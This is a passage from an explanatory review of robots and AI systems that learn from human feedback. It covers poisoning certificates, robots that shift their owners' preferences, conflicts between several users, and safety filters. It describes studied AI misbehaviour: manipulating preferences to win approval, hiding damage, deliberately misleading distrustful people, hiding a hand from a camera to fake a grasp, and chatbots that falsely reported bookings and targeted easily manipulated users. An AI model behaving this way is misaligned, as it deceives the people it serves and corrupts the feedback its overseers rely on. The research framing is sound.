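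A force sensor can't identify anyone, so the robot would need a camera, a voice check or a badge. Badges are practical in a warehouse, but a log of who corrected the robot also shows who slowed it down, and workers may stop giving honest corrections if a manager can read it. *Who Should I Believe?* suggests that the strict access controls used in factories and laboratories may not be practical in homes, and notes that little research exists on the alternatives.

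Identity checks are weakest against abusers, who often have legitimate access. *Abusing the Internet of Medical Things* (2026) calls them "UI-bound adversaries" because they work through a device's ordinary interface and need no hacking skill. They may share the victim's account or force the victim to reveal a password. Alshehri and Ben Salem (2020), in *Are Smart Home Devices Abandoning IPV Victims?*, found that smart-home devices give their owners power over partners in the same household. If a robot learned only from its registered owner, and the owner was the abuser, the victim could not teach it to keep its distance. Letting anyone make the robot stop or back away, even people it doesn't learn from, would at least preserve the most urgent corrections.

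### What a certificate against poisoning guarantees

Computer scientists call deliberately bad training data *poisoning*. Most guarantees against it assume the attacker corrupts a fixed set of data before training begins, but someone living with a robot can watch how it responds and adjust their feedback. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) provides a guarantee for this harder case.

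In one model of this problem, a learner updates its parameters after every piece of data. With a fixed probability, the next piece comes from an attacker, who can see everything the learner has done and choose any value within set bounds. A certificate is an upper limit on the learner's long-run average loss that holds whatever the attacker's strategy.

No one could check every strategy one by one. The proof instead assigns a number λ to every possible state of the learner, and finds the largest value that this sum can take:

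loss now + expected λ after the next update − λ now

Over a long run the λ terms almost cancel, because the state after one update is the starting state for the next, so the average loss can't exceed that largest value. Any choice of λ gives a valid upper limit, and Bose and colleagues search a family of simple functions for one that makes the limit low.

Suppose a robot learns how high to carry a cup by moving its estimate a fraction of the way towards each new piece of feedback. Honest feedback always gives the right height, and hostile feedback is limited to 10 centimetres above it. If 5% of the feedback is hostile, the estimate will be at most half a centimetre too high on average in the long run. If 40% is hostile, as it might be in a home where one person often misleads the robot, the average error could reach 4 centimetres.

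Bose and colleagues computed certificates for estimating an average and for classifiers that separate two groups with a straight boundary. They tested the certificates on artificial data, on three standard image collections with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned, and on HelpSteer, a set of ratings of language-model answers. In the image tests, the attacks they tried always did less damage than the certified limit. They also used the certificates to choose safer settings for the learner, which made it somewhat less accurate when nobody attacked. They did not test robots, and they left extending the method to deep networks that learn from people for future work.

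This kind of guarantee would suit a company that pools feedback from thousands of customers better than a robot in one kitchen. With many users, it is reasonable to assume that a small, steady share of the feedback is hostile. In one kitchen, a bored child may push the arm twenty times in a row and then not touch it for a month. The certified learners also slightly reduce the influence of old data as new data arrives, which stops their parameters from growing without limit. Adding this to the push formula, which lacks it, would bring the robot closer to the conditions of the proof, but each correction about soup or table height would then erase a little of what the owner had taught it about the laptop.

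## Robots that come to shape the feedback they receive

A robot that learns from its owner's feedback also influences that feedback, because people get used to how a machine does things, and this affects what they complain about. If the robot's objective is to maximize approval, it can increase approval by changing what its owner approves of.

Suppose a coffee robot's owner wants the cup on the right. The robot is clumsier on that side and sometimes spills, so the owner rates those mornings 6 out of 10. On the left it never spills, but the owner has to reach across and rates the first four mornings 2. After that, the owner is used to reaching and rates every morning 9. Over a week, the right side earns 42 points and the left earns 35. Over 30 days, the right earns 180 and the left 242. The left side's total overtakes the right's on the tenth morning, so a robot that maximizes its total rating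 over a month will put the cup on the left despite the owner's request, and the owner will come to accept it.

The robot could also change what the owner sees rather than what the owner wants. If it chips a mug and turns the chip towards the wall, it gets the same rating as if it had not chipped the mug. The robot doesn't need any idea of deceiving anyone in either case. It only has to try the behaviour once through trial and error and receive a high rating.

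*Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics* (Franklin and Ashton, 2022) argues that any robot that adapts to people's preferences will also change those preferences, because people often form preferences from what they have already been doing. It adds that such a robot might make people more predictable, and so easier to please. The short paper contains no experiment, and its claim that robots influence people more than other technologies do is only partly supported. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani et al., 2026), a review of robots that adapt to individuals, cites healthcare studies in which people followed a robot's instructions more readily than a tablet's. It also cites studies that found no difference in trust between a robot and a virtual character or a smart speaker.

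### Why learning from pushes is fairly safe, and how the incentive returns

The push-learning robot has little incentive to influence its owner, because it never plans around future human input and its score doesn't rise when it is left alone. It may still change people's behavior by accident. For example, if it moves so fast that its owner gives up pushing it, it will get less feedback.

The incentive to shape feedback returns if the maker trains the robot for long-run approval, even when the robot chooses only its next movement. Suppose a model predicts how satisfied a customer will be at the end of the month, given the situation and the movement the robot is considering. The robot picks the movement with the highest predicted satisfaction, and the maker uses the results to train the next version of the model. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll,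 Foote and colleagues (2024) show that each round repeats the two steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, estimating how well the current policy does in the long run and then improving on it. If the predictions are accurate enough, the rounds lead to the same policy a far-sighted planner would have chosen. Their example is YouTube, which in 2016 recommended each video according to how long it expected the whole viewing session to last. A company that scored its home robots by subscription renewals would set up the same process.

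Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result for a simplified world in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and one action permanently switches them from the first to the second. If the best average rating after the switch is higher than the best average rating without it, a system that maximizes the person's total rating will cause the switch, provided it plans far enough ahead. The coffee owner's ratings follow the same pattern, because 9 is more than 6.

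Planning less far ahead removes some of these incentives but can create others. A recommender that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, because it counts the immediate click but not the later loss of the user's trust.

### Whose wishes should count

If a person's preferences can change, the robot's designer has to decide which version of the person does the scoring. Carroll and colleagues set this out by giving the person a different reward function for each state of mind. The robot can then add up, over all the steps of an interaction,

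- the score of each step by the person's wishes at that moment,
- the score of each step by the person's final wishes, or
- the score of each step by the person's initial wishes.

Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts out as a sceptic who rates doing nothing at 10 and seeing a conspiracy theory at −100. Seeing one turns him into a believer, who rates each theory at 100 and doing nothing at −100. If the system then does nothing, he becomes a sceptic again.

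If each step is scored by Bob's wishes at the time, converting him scores higher than doing nothing once the system plans at least three steps ahead. Three steps of doing nothing score 30, while three conspiracy theories score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Over two steps, doing nothing scores 20 and conversion scores 0. Scoring by his final wishes is worse, because the converted Bob approves of everything that converted him. His initial objection is never counted, so conversion scores higher even over a single step.

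Scoring the system by Bob's initial wishes removes its incentive to give him new ones. This protects Bob if he starts as a sceptic. But if he was already a believer when it learned his wishes, the system will keep him a believer and win him back if he begins to doubt. Retraining on fresh feedback may not help, because by then Bob will ask for more of the same.

A system judged by a person's initial wishes can even be rewarded for changing that person. In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that optimizes for his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however miserable he becomes.

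### A robot that blocks the plates

In a thought experiment, Carroll and colleagues apply the same three choices to a cooking game in which a human and a robot make soup together. They adapt the game from *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which uses a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. That paper points out that an AI partner could keep a person away from the onions for so long that the person picks up only tomatoes afterwards.

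In the version by Carroll and colleagues, each soup needs three onions and one plate and is worth 25 points. The human also enjoys some jobs more than others. A number θ between 0 and 1 says how much they like handling onions, and the human's score is

score = soup points + θ × (onions delivered) + (1 − θ) × (plates delivered)

People come to like what they do, so each onion the human delivers moves their preference, θ, halfway towards 1, and each plate moves it halfway towards 0.

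If the human starts at θ = 0, they care only about plates, and each soup gives them 25 points plus 1 for the plate. A person who loved onions would get 25 plus 3, because every soup needs three onions. A robot that scores by the human's current wishes therefore gains by standing in front of the plates until the human gives up and fetches onions. Under the formula, the human gets 0 points from the first onion, 0.5 from the second and 0.75 from the third, so the first three onions already give 1.25 points, more than the 1 point for a plate. A robot that scores by the human's final wishes also blocks the plates.

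The gain is small, though. If the team makes one fewer soup because the robot blocks the plates, the robot loses 26 points and recovers at most 2 with each later soup, so it needs at least 13 more soups to break even. Influence usually requires a loss like this, so whether the robot benefits overall depends on how long the game lasts.

A robot that scores outcomes by the human's initial wishes blocks the onions instead. Suppose the human wanders over to the onions and could easily drop one in a pot on the way back. That would help the team, but it would also raise θ to 0.5, and the human might then start choosing onions over plates. The robot's score counts only plates and soups, so it gets in the way to stop the human from discovering a new preference. In all three cases, the robot would look clumsy to an observer.

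### Experiments on robots that influence people

Robotics researchers have mostly studied influence over people as something useful. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh et al., 2025) defines it as robot behaviour that changes what a person does in a way that raises the robot's reward. For instance, a self-driving car can edge into a lane so that the driver behind makes room. This works the first few times, but then drivers learn what the car is doing, and some speed up to block it.

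Earlier methods fail when people change how they react to the robot, because they assume that a person always reacts in the same way. In the method by Sagheb and colleagues, the robot tracks two hidden quantities, the person's current strategy and how that strategy shifts in response to the robot, and uses both to choose its actions. In one study, 11 people interacted with a drone, and in another, 20 people drove a simulated car alongside an autonomous one. Over more than 25 repeated interactions, the new method maintained its influence on people better than earlier methods did.

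Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, found a less welcome kind of influence in simulation. A robot scouts 15 sites for threats and advises a human at each one whether to put on heavy protective gear. The simulation models the human's trust as the share of good experiences with the robot, counting a failure twice as much as a success. The robot assumes that a person who distrusts it will do the opposite of what it advises.

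If the robot assumes that distrustful people will do the opposite of what it advises, a fully distrustful person is as useful to it as a fully trusting one, because it can get the right action by giving bad advice. A person who partly trusts it is less useful, so the robot tries to make them fully trusting or fully distrustful. Distrust is quicker to produce. Starting from 100 units of good experience and 100 of bad, one success raises trust from 0.50 to 0.52, while one failure lowers it to 0.45. Near the midpoint, the best policy was therefore to mislead the person on purpose. When the robot instead assumed that distrustful people would ignore its advice and use their own judgement, it did not mislead them because it had nothing to gain from doing so.

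The researchers then added a bonus for advice that turned out to be right. This stopped the manipulation in most situations, but not at the last site, where the robot had no later cooperation to protect and the bonus had shrunk from about 30 points to 0.04. When trust started high, the bonus did not noticeably lower the team's average score. When trust started low and people did reverse the advice, it lowered the score from −768 to −833 with an accurate robot. If people in fact ignored the advice, it raised the score from −809 to −763. The design is sensible because it rewards the robot for being right, whereas a bonus for being trusted would have given the robot another reason to manipulate people. But the study used only simulated people, and few real people are likely to reverse a robot's advice as consistently.

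A robot can also shape feedback to make it more informative. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026), the robot steers a person towards situations where their next action will reveal their goal. For example, someone mixing batter could be making pancakes or muffins. Suppose that at the next step 90% of pancake makers would reach for a frying pan, but only 10% of muffin makers would. If the robot initially considers the two equally likely, seeing the person reach for the pan makes it 90% sure of pancakes, so bringing that step forward helps it identify the goal sooner. In a cooking task and a game of hide-and-seek, both in simulation and on real robots, this method identified people's goals earlier and more accurately than the alternatives.

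Ghose and colleagues assume that the person has one goal throughout the task, so the robot only reveals an existing preference. If someone hasn't decided what to cook, the robot's early push towards the frying pan might determine what they choose.

None of these experiments tested a physical robot that both plans for how people will change and updates its objective from their feedback. The robots of Sagheb and colleagues plan for such changes, but their objective stays fixed, so they have no incentive to seek approval. The robot that exploited distrust existed only in simulation. Over months in a real home, a robot might easily shift its owner's ratings, or the owner might catch on, as the drivers did.

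### Feedback gaming

The best evidence that systems learn to get approval they do not deserve comes from simulation and from language models. In *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI described a simulated robot that people trained by comparing video clips of its behaviour. It was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like grasping to the judges. The judges' wishes had not changed, so the researchers could fix the problem by adding thick lines to the scene to help the judges see depth.

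Language models later showed the same pattern with more serious consequences. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on the approval of simulated users. Some learned to tell users that a failed booking had gone through, and others learned to encourage harmful habits. When only 2% of users were easy to manipulate, the model learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else, so an average over all users would have looked fine. Extra safety training and a second model acting as a judge helped in some settings, but in others the manipulation became subtler.

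Feedback from real users has since produced milder versions of the problem. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The company said a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

A household robot has fewer words to flatter its owner with, but it can influence feedback through its face, its voice and its control over what the owner finds in the kitchen. People in the cute-robot study praised a failing robot generously, so even slight influence may be enough to win praise.

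### Where support becomes manipulation

Much of the influence that robots have on people is welcome. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023), a robot arm learned how beginners' understanding of it changes with practice, and chose movements that corrected their mistaken ideas, such as the belief that it would stop instantly. In a user study, this helped people control the arm better. Physiotherapy also depends on changing what a patient is willing to do, and a car could hardly merge without influencing other drivers.

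Andriella and colleagues propose that influence can be acceptable if it helps users reach their own goals, happens openly, and can be refused by users who know what they are refusing. They consider it manipulation when it exploits how people think or feel mainly to benefit the system or its designer, at the expense of what users would want on reflection. By this standard, a rehabilitation robot that urges a patient through an unpleasant exercise may be supporting them, while one that sticks to comfortable exercises to keep its engagement figures up may be manipulating them.

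The teaching robot clearly passes the first test, but it is less certain to pass the second, because Tian and colleagues allow for people who don't know how the robot is guiding them. The coffee robot that moves the cup to the left fails all three, even if the owner ends up happier. It could pass by telling the owner that it spills less on the left and asking whether they would like to try that for a week.

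The tests are hardest to apply in the places where care robots would work. A resident with advanced dementia may be unable to give an informed refusal, and someone else then has to judge what they would want. Andriella and colleagues mention an older person in a care home who refused to sleep without their PARO robotic seal. Most measures of engagement would count this as a success. The seal might comfort the person, but they might also have become dependent on it without anyone choosing that.

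An example from Carroll and colleagues suggests that no formula based on preferences alone can separate acceptable from unacceptable influence. Diana is slumped on the sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates being nudged while she is tired but is glad of it once she is energised. Her ratings are identical to Bob's in the conspiracy theory example. Many people would approve of the trainer and object to the conspiracy theories, yet any rule based only on the ratings must treat the two cases alike. Designers have to consider something else, such as the purpose of the influence and whether the person agreed to it beforehand.

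### Proposed remedies

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, including scoring by current, final and initial wishes, and find that each one either permits harmful influence or is too cautious to be much use. One proposal is to score behaviour by the wishes the person would have had without the robot. This avoids holding people to their old wishes, but it rules out helping anyone to change for the better, and it would still push the reluctant poet into poetry. It also requires guessing how an owner would have developed without the robot.

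Their own proposal requires the robot to be at least as good as no robot, in the eyes of every version of the person that could come about:

expected score with the robot ≥ expected score without it, for every possible set of wishes

Among the policies that pass, the robot picks one where switching to another passing policy could not raise one version of the person's rating without lowering another's. Say the coffee owner would rate making their own coffee at 5, both before and after getting used to the left side. Serving on the left fails because the original owner rates it 2. Serving on the right passes if both versions rate it 6. But if the owner who had got used to the left would rate the right side only 4, both options fail and the robot must not serve the coffee. Doing nothing is also the only policy that passes in Bob's case. Applying the rule also requires knowing how people would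 rate things in states of mind they have never been in. Carroll and colleagues suggest learning this from many different people, which might be feasible for a company with a large fleet but not for a robot in one kitchen.

For now, the more practical protection is probably to keep approval out of the robot's long-term score. A push can still change the weight on laptops, but the robot gets no reward for a quiet month or a renewed subscription. Such a robot will be worse at jobs like rehabilitation, where the benefit comes from changing the person over months. Those robots need a measure of success that doesn't depend on whether the patient liked the session, such as how far they can lift an arm. Andriella and colleagues recommend measuring people's independence, confidence and retained skills over time, because a robot that takes over too much will look successful on engagement and efficiency.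 A maker could also give some households a version that doesn't learn and compare how ratings and habits change in the two groups. If ratings rise only in homes with the learning version while spills stay the same, the rise probably comes more from changes in the owners than from better service.

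## When users want different things

A care-home resident wants a robot that fetches things to stop half a metre from the chair, so that the resident can take a cup from its tray without leaning. The carer wants it to stop 1.5 metres away, where nobody will stumble over it when the resident stands up. Both give honest feedback, pushing the robot whenever it stops somewhere they don't want it.

A robot that assumes it has only one user treats all these pushes as evidence about the same person. Suppose each push moves its stopping distance halfway towards what the person pushing wants. If the two take turns, the distance ends up alternating between 0.83 and 1.17 metres, and each of them probably concludes that the robot keeps forgetting. Smaller updates reduce the swings, but the robot then settles at an average that depends on how often each person pushes. If the carer pushes four times as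 often as the resident, the average is 1.3 metres, which neither of them asked for and may be out of the resident's reach. If the resident is frail, their weaker pushes shift the average further towards what the carer wants. Bobu and colleagues' method for discounting unexplained pushes wouldn't detect the conflict, because each push makes sense by itself.

### Adding up the scores

If the robot can tell the two people apart, it can learn how each one scores the options and choose the distance with the highest combined score.

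| | 0.5 m | 1.0 m | 1.5 m | Robot stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident's honest scores | 10 | 6 | 1 | |
| Carer's honest scores | 0 | 6 | 8 | |
| Total | 10 | 12 | 9 | 1.0 m |
| Total if the resident doubles every score | 20 | 18 | 10 | 0.5 m |
| Total of honest scores, rescaled | 1 | 1.31 | 1 | 1.0 m |
| Total, rescaled, if the resident reports 10, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | tie |

If both people score honestly, the total is highest at 1.0 metre, which is neither person's favourite but suits both fairly well. Adding the scores only works if both people use the numbers in the same way. A resident who doubles every score gets the robot to stop at 0.5 metres instead. Rescaling each person's scores to run from 0 to 1 removes that advantage, but it also hides how much the outcome matters to each person. A resident who can barely reach the cup then counts no more than a carer who mildly prefers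 a tidy room.

Rescaling doesn't stop the resident from lying about the middle option. Reporting 10, 1, 1 eliminates 1.0 metre and leaves a tie between the extremes. If the robot breaks the tie with a coin toss, the resident gets an average of 5.5 points by their honest scores, slightly less than the 6 they would get by telling the truth. But the resident gains by lying if the robot breaks ties in favour of the shorter distance, or if their honest score for 1.0 metre is 5. If the carer lies in the same way, the distance that suits both gets no points.

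Unlike those who mislead a robot for fun or out of malice, these people have a legitimate interest in the result, so the robot can't simply ignore them.

### Making people live with their demonstrations

An *assistance game* is a mathematical model of a robot that acts for a person but must work out what that person wants. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to several people with different wishes. The people first demonstrate what they want, and the robot then acts for the group, for instance by maximising the sum of their scores. Each person cares about their own score, so they may gain by demonstrating a false preference.

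A theorem from voting theory limits what a designer can do about this. If people care much less about the demonstration than about what the robot does afterwards, a rule that doesn't use chance can always give each person a best way to behave, whatever the others do, only if it allows just two outcomes or lets one person decide. A designer who uses chance can only mix rules of these kinds. For example, the robot could toss a coin each morning and follow either the resident's favourite or the carer's. Neither would have a reason to lie, but their honest scores would total 9.5 on average, compared with 12 if the robot always stopped at 1.0 metre.

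Exaggerating well is also easy. Many learning methods pool everyone's demonstrations and look for an objective that reproduces their average. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in a follow-up with the same main title, show that a strategic person should get as close as possible to demonstrating

*N* × (what they want) − (sum of what the others demonstrate)

where *N* is the number of people. If the carer demonstrates 1.5 metres, a resident who wants 0.5 should aim for 2 × 0.5 − 1.5 = −0.5 metres. That is impossible, so the resident pulls the robot right up to the chair, and the average falls from 1.0 to 0.75 metres. The carer's best reply is 2 × 1.5 − 0 = 3 metres, which brings the average to exactly 1.5. The carer wins because there is more floor behind the robot than in front of it.

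Both papers propose making people act out their wishes instead of reporting them. A resident who pulls the robot right up to the chair has to sit with it there, which makes exaggerating less attractive. The follow-up writes a person's total as

β × (score of their own demonstration) + (score of what the robot does afterwards)

Here β measures how much the demonstration matters to them, and is unrelated to the β in the model of how people push. If scores are whole numbers from 0 to *M*, honesty is everyone's best strategy when β is greater than *M*. With scores up to 10, someone who falsely demonstrates a stopping distance loses at least β points and can gain at most 10. Values of β below *M* also help. When three people vote on three options, a third of all possible preferences give a voter some reason to vote tactically if β is 0, but only a ninth do if β is 1.

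This would suit a robot that people mostly operate by hand. A care robot is nearly the opposite. A few pushes may determine how it behaves for months, so β is small. In the follow-up's simulated grid world, the strategic person had a reason to be honest only when β was above 100.

Honest demonstrations also reveal only people's favourites. The robot would see 0.5 and 1.5 metres and never learn that 1.0 suits both. Fickinger and colleagues therefore let people take turns choosing, and the robot carries out a choice only if that person hasn't made it before. This leads people to reveal their second and third choices. The robot then picks an option by a lottery that partly favours high rankings. The lottery limits how bad the result can be, but with the scores above, it would pick 1.0 metre only about 30% of the time, less often than either extreme. Neither paper includes tests with real people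 or physical robots.

### Weighing reasons

*Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, Andriella and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that weighs the reasons people give for what they want, which a score doesn't record. In the paper's case study, a robot is testing how frail an older person is. One of the tests goes wrong, and the caregiver and the care recipient disagree about whether to repeat it. Before the session, each had selected reasons from a list that the researchers drew up with health professionals and care recipients. The robot adds its own observations, such as a loss of balance.

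Each option and each reason starts with a base strength, usually 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For each one, the robot adds the strengths of the reasons in favour, subtracts those against, and calls the result *E*. If *E* is positive,

strength = base + (1 − base) × *E*² / (1 + *E*²)

and if *E* is negative,

strength = base − base × *E*² / (1 + *E*²)

Suppose the caregiver gives two reasons for repeating the test and the care recipient gives one against it, lack of time. For repeating, *E* is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, which gives a strength of 0.6. Not repeating gets 0.4, so the robot repeats the test. The care recipient then loses their balance, which activates another reason against repeating, the risk of a fall, with a strength of 0.6. *E* drops to −0.1, the strengths become 0.495 for repeating and 0.505 for not repeating, and the robot decides not to repeat the next tests.

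Civit and colleagues then computed the decision for every combination of reasons in which the caregiver wanted a repeat and the care recipient didn't. About 83% of the 262,144 combinations came out against repeating. Without the arguments about falling, the figure was 49.5%, so a large part of the robot's caution came from its observations of risk. These are shares of possible combinations, so they are a poor guide to how often real patients would get their way. The researchers have not yet tried the method in a live dispute.

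The method can change its decision at once without retraining, and a person can trace which reasons mattered. But instead of exaggerating scores, users can manipulate the decision by adding reasons. Before the loss of balance, the care recipient could have reversed the decision by also selecting "I feel unwell" and "I don't feel safe doing the physical tests", whether or not they were true. The method also favours people who can put their reasons into words, which may exclude someone who has had a stroke. Civit and colleagues leave detecting manipulation to future work. They suggest that a caregiver's health arguments might deserve more weight, but warn that this could favour caregivers at the expense of the care recipient's autonomy.

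### A few policies for many people, or a profile for each

A manufacturer with thousands of customers can give different people different robots. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) argues for offering a small number of policies, because a single policy neglects users with minority preferences and a separate one for each user leaves the company with too many to test. Its example is the powered exoskeleton, for which US medical-device rules require software validation and risk analysis.

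Users mark short recordings of a robot's behaviour as good or bad. The method groups users by which of a few candidate objectives best explains their marks, then retrains each objective on its group's marks. It repeats these two steps. It also gives a little weight to everyone else's marks, so that a very small group doesn't produce an erratic objective. Finally, it trains one policy for each group.

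Kim and colleagues tested this with 30 scripted users and four simulated walking or running robots. Each user marked 50 or 100 recordings. Three or five policies served users better than one shared policy or models fitted to individuals, both on average and among the worst-off 30%. This largely held when the researchers corrupted 16% or 28% of the marks. The individual models did worse because each had so little data, so more feedback might improve them. The worst-off 30% is nine users, and their average could hide one whom every policy serves badly.

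This also does not settle the dispute in the care home, because the resident and the carer may belong to different groups and the robot still has to stop somewhere.

Keeping a separate profile for each user leaves the same gap. *LEMUR* (2026) learns a reward model for each teacher. In a test with a simulated running robot and two scripted teachers, it achieved over 90% of what a system trained on their true wishes could, even when those wishes were far apart. Disagreement needn't stop a robot from learning what each person wants. If the robot recognises people reliably, it can stop at 0.5 metres when it is alone with the resident and stay back when the carer is helping the resident to stand. Separate profiles might resolve many everyday conflicts, because people often want different things at different times.

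When two users make conflicting requests at the same time, the robot could tell them about the conflict. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, gives a robot a lower score for simply carrying out one side's request. In two of its conflict types, the robot must name the people affected or the rule at stake, then propose a compromise, an order for handling the requests, or a refusal.

### Who has the last word

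A simpler approach is to give each user a fixed role. *Designing for Caregiving* (2022) suggests that a care robot could check with the caregiver whenever a resident asks for something outside their prescribed care. When one person decides, nobody can gain by exaggerating to the robot, so this kind of rule is an exception to the voting theorem. The drawback is that the resident has no say unless the caregiver listens.

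Roles also don't determine how the robot should treat people who aren't present. In a scenario from *Considerations for End-User Development in the Caregiving Domain* (2024), a caregiver interrupts a robot that is delivering water and sends it to tell a resident that their shower will be late because of an emergency. The resident asks who had the accident, but the robot must not answer, because that person has a right to privacy.

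Staff and older people tend to see control differently. In *The Effects of Stakeholder Perceptions on the Use of Humanoid Robots*, older participants gave more importance than caregivers did to controlling the robot and being able to switch it off for privacy. The review *Nursing Staff’s Perspectives of Care Robots for Assisted Living Facilities* found nursing staff divided on this. Control may give residents more autonomy, but staff are responsible for keeping them safe, so a carer who has to answer for a fall has a reason to restrict the robot that the resident doesn't share.

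The largest of these opinion studies, *Ethical values and social care robots for older people* (Draper and Sorell, 2017), presented fictional disputes to 21 focus groups with 123 participants in France, the Netherlands and the UK. Older people, unpaid carers (including relatives) and paid carers all preferred compromise, persuasion or negotiation. If that failed, older people tended to think that the older person's wishes should prevail, and unpaid carers accepted that they might have to give in, but paid carers were less willing to do so. Participants doubted that a robot could negotiate, and many assumed that a human would have to do it.

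Some participants resolved the disputes by imagining an agreement the user had made before the robot arrived. A household could similarly agree in advance on who may teach the robot what. This would help with foreseeable conflicts, but the household can't anticipate everything the robot might learn. One participant also pointed out that the argument holds only if the user has a free choice, which someone doesn't have if the alternative to the robot is a care home.

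In *Navigating autonomy, privacy, and ageism in robot home care with aged users*, Liedo (2024) draws on care ethics, which treats autonomy as dependent on relationships. She argues that a robot should never overrule a competent older person for that person's own good. If a relative tries to stop someone from salting their food, their relationship may justify it, but a robot has no such relationship. People rather than robots should therefore handle conflicts between autonomy and well-being. This is persuasive for competent adults, but Liedo considers this kind of robot unsuitable for anyone who is no longer competent, which excludes many people with dementia.

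Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, found a similar boundary in a nursing home. They asked 23 residents, caregivers, therapists, relatives and bystanders about a robot that would take residents to therapy. All the groups agreed that a resident could refuse to go, although everyone except the residents wanted the robot to try to motivate the resident first. Participants disagreed more about whether residents could walk back alone. One caregiver said that some residents can't assess the danger, and that safety comes first then.

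### Taste and danger

The carer's scores of 0, 6 and 8 would look the same whether they found the robot untidy or feared that the resident would trip over it. Adding up scores is reasonable for a conflict about tidiness, but in a conflict about safety it lets a strong enough preference outweigh someone's injury. It would be better to remove the dangerous options before adding up the scores. If the risk of a fall rules out 0.5 metres, the remaining totals are 12 and 9, and the robot stops at 1.0 metre however much the resident exaggerates their score for 0.5 metres.

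Draper and Sorell's participants made roughly this distinction when they discussed Louis, a fictional 75-year-old who falls about once a week. He doesn't want his robot to alert his family, and he once lay on the floor for hours. The predominant view in every group was that the robot should call for help even against his wishes. On this view, Louis could choose whom it called and, within limits, how long it waited, but he couldn't turn the alert off. Participants gave his family much less say over his online poker. They didn't think relatives could stop him merely to protect their inheritance, though a limit on his stakes seemed justified if he was getting into debt.

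Many cases fall between these. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) simulates a resident who doesn't take their medicine. The robot can report this to a care worker, remind the resident again or accept the refusal. The right choice surely depends on whether the medicine is a vitamin pill or insulin, which the robot can't learn from the resident's preferences. The choice also depends on who is at risk. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023) discusses a resident with a mental condition who asks a robot for a knife in a dining room. Even someone who gives autonomy great weight could refuse that request, because other people might get hurt.

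If danger overrides preference, people have a reason to describe their preferences as dangers. A carer who dislikes having the robot underfoot can always say that the resident might trip. Someone without a stake in the argument, perhaps a physiotherapist, would need to check whether the resident can get past the robot safely at half a metre. (Limits that no user may loosen are a separate protection.)

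A robot built on a pretrained model may not follow the ruling. In *RobotValues*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) tested ten vision-language models on 8,707 artificially generated household scenes in which human values conflicted. By default, the models tended to favour safety and accommodating people's routines over privacy. When told to prioritise a value that went against their defaults, the models chose the wrong action 80% of the time on average. A care home that tells such a robot to put privacy first would have to test whether it obeys.

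### Guests and employees

Distinguishing taste from danger also helps outside care settings, although there is less evidence there. Suppose an owner likes the robot to greet visitors up close and a guest wants it to stay across the room. The robot should back away at once, because the guest may be frightened or unsteady. But the owner should normally decide how it behaves after the guest has left, so the guest's push needn't change its objective permanently. Members of the same household are harder to rank. In *Designing Robots for Families* (2026), a parent appreciated that the robot had reinforced her message about family cooperation while she was preparing dinner. If the robot had learned from her approval, it might have begun to take her side more often without the family agreeing to that.

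In a warehouse, an employer may want a robot to hand over parcels quickly while a worker wants it to slow down. The employer can reasonably decide which parcels go first, but it is the worker's hands that could get hurt. The worker might exaggerate discomfort to get an easier pace, and the employer might dismiss real pain as exaggeration. Fickinger and colleagues propose discouraging exaggeration by making people give something up when they demonstrate what they want. But a worker paid by the parcel loses money on every slow handover they demonstrate, so this could also discourage them from correcting a robot that is hurting them.

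## Preventing harm while the robot learns

A robot can hurt users while it learns, even when they agree on what they want from it. The danger has two sources, which require different precautions.

A robot that learns by trial and error has to *explore*, which means trying actions whose results are uncertain in order to learn from them. If it only repeats the way it knows to hold a cup, it will never find a better one. According to *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), an exploring robot can break fragile objects, knock things out of its own reach, or damage its arm by hitting something. In a kitchen, it could also hit a person.

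A robot can also cause harm by acting with full confidence on an objective that has just changed. The arm that learns from pushes never explores, but it follows a weight it learned a minute ago as firmly as one it has used for years. If someone accidentally teaches it to carry cups lower, on its next trip it will carry hot coffee along the lowest route across the counter at normal speed.

An owner can restrict exploration to an empty room or a low speed, but this doesn't help with a new objective, because the robot acts on it during ordinary service with people around. Making the robot cautious when it is uncertain doesn't help much either, because a robot that has no feature for something the user cares about can be confident and wrong.

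The check that prevents the robot from hitting people needs to be separate from the part that learns from users. Users' pushes change the weights in the robot's objective, so a strong enough learned preference for speed could outweigh even a heavy penalty for hitting people.

### How a safety filter works

A *safety filter* is a separate layer that checks each action the policy proposes and replaces it if it could lead to harm. Engineers first define the states that must never occur, such as the robot's base touching a person. Then, many times a second, the robot goes through these steps:

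1. The policy proposes an action, such as continuing at the current speed.
2. The filter predicts where that action leads, and whether the robot could still avoid every forbidden state from there. Checking only for contact would be too late, because a robot moving fast 10 centimetres from someone's leg has no way left to avoid it.
3. If harm would still be avoidable, the action goes through unchanged. Otherwise the filter looks for the nearest acceptable action, such as the same direction at a lower speed.
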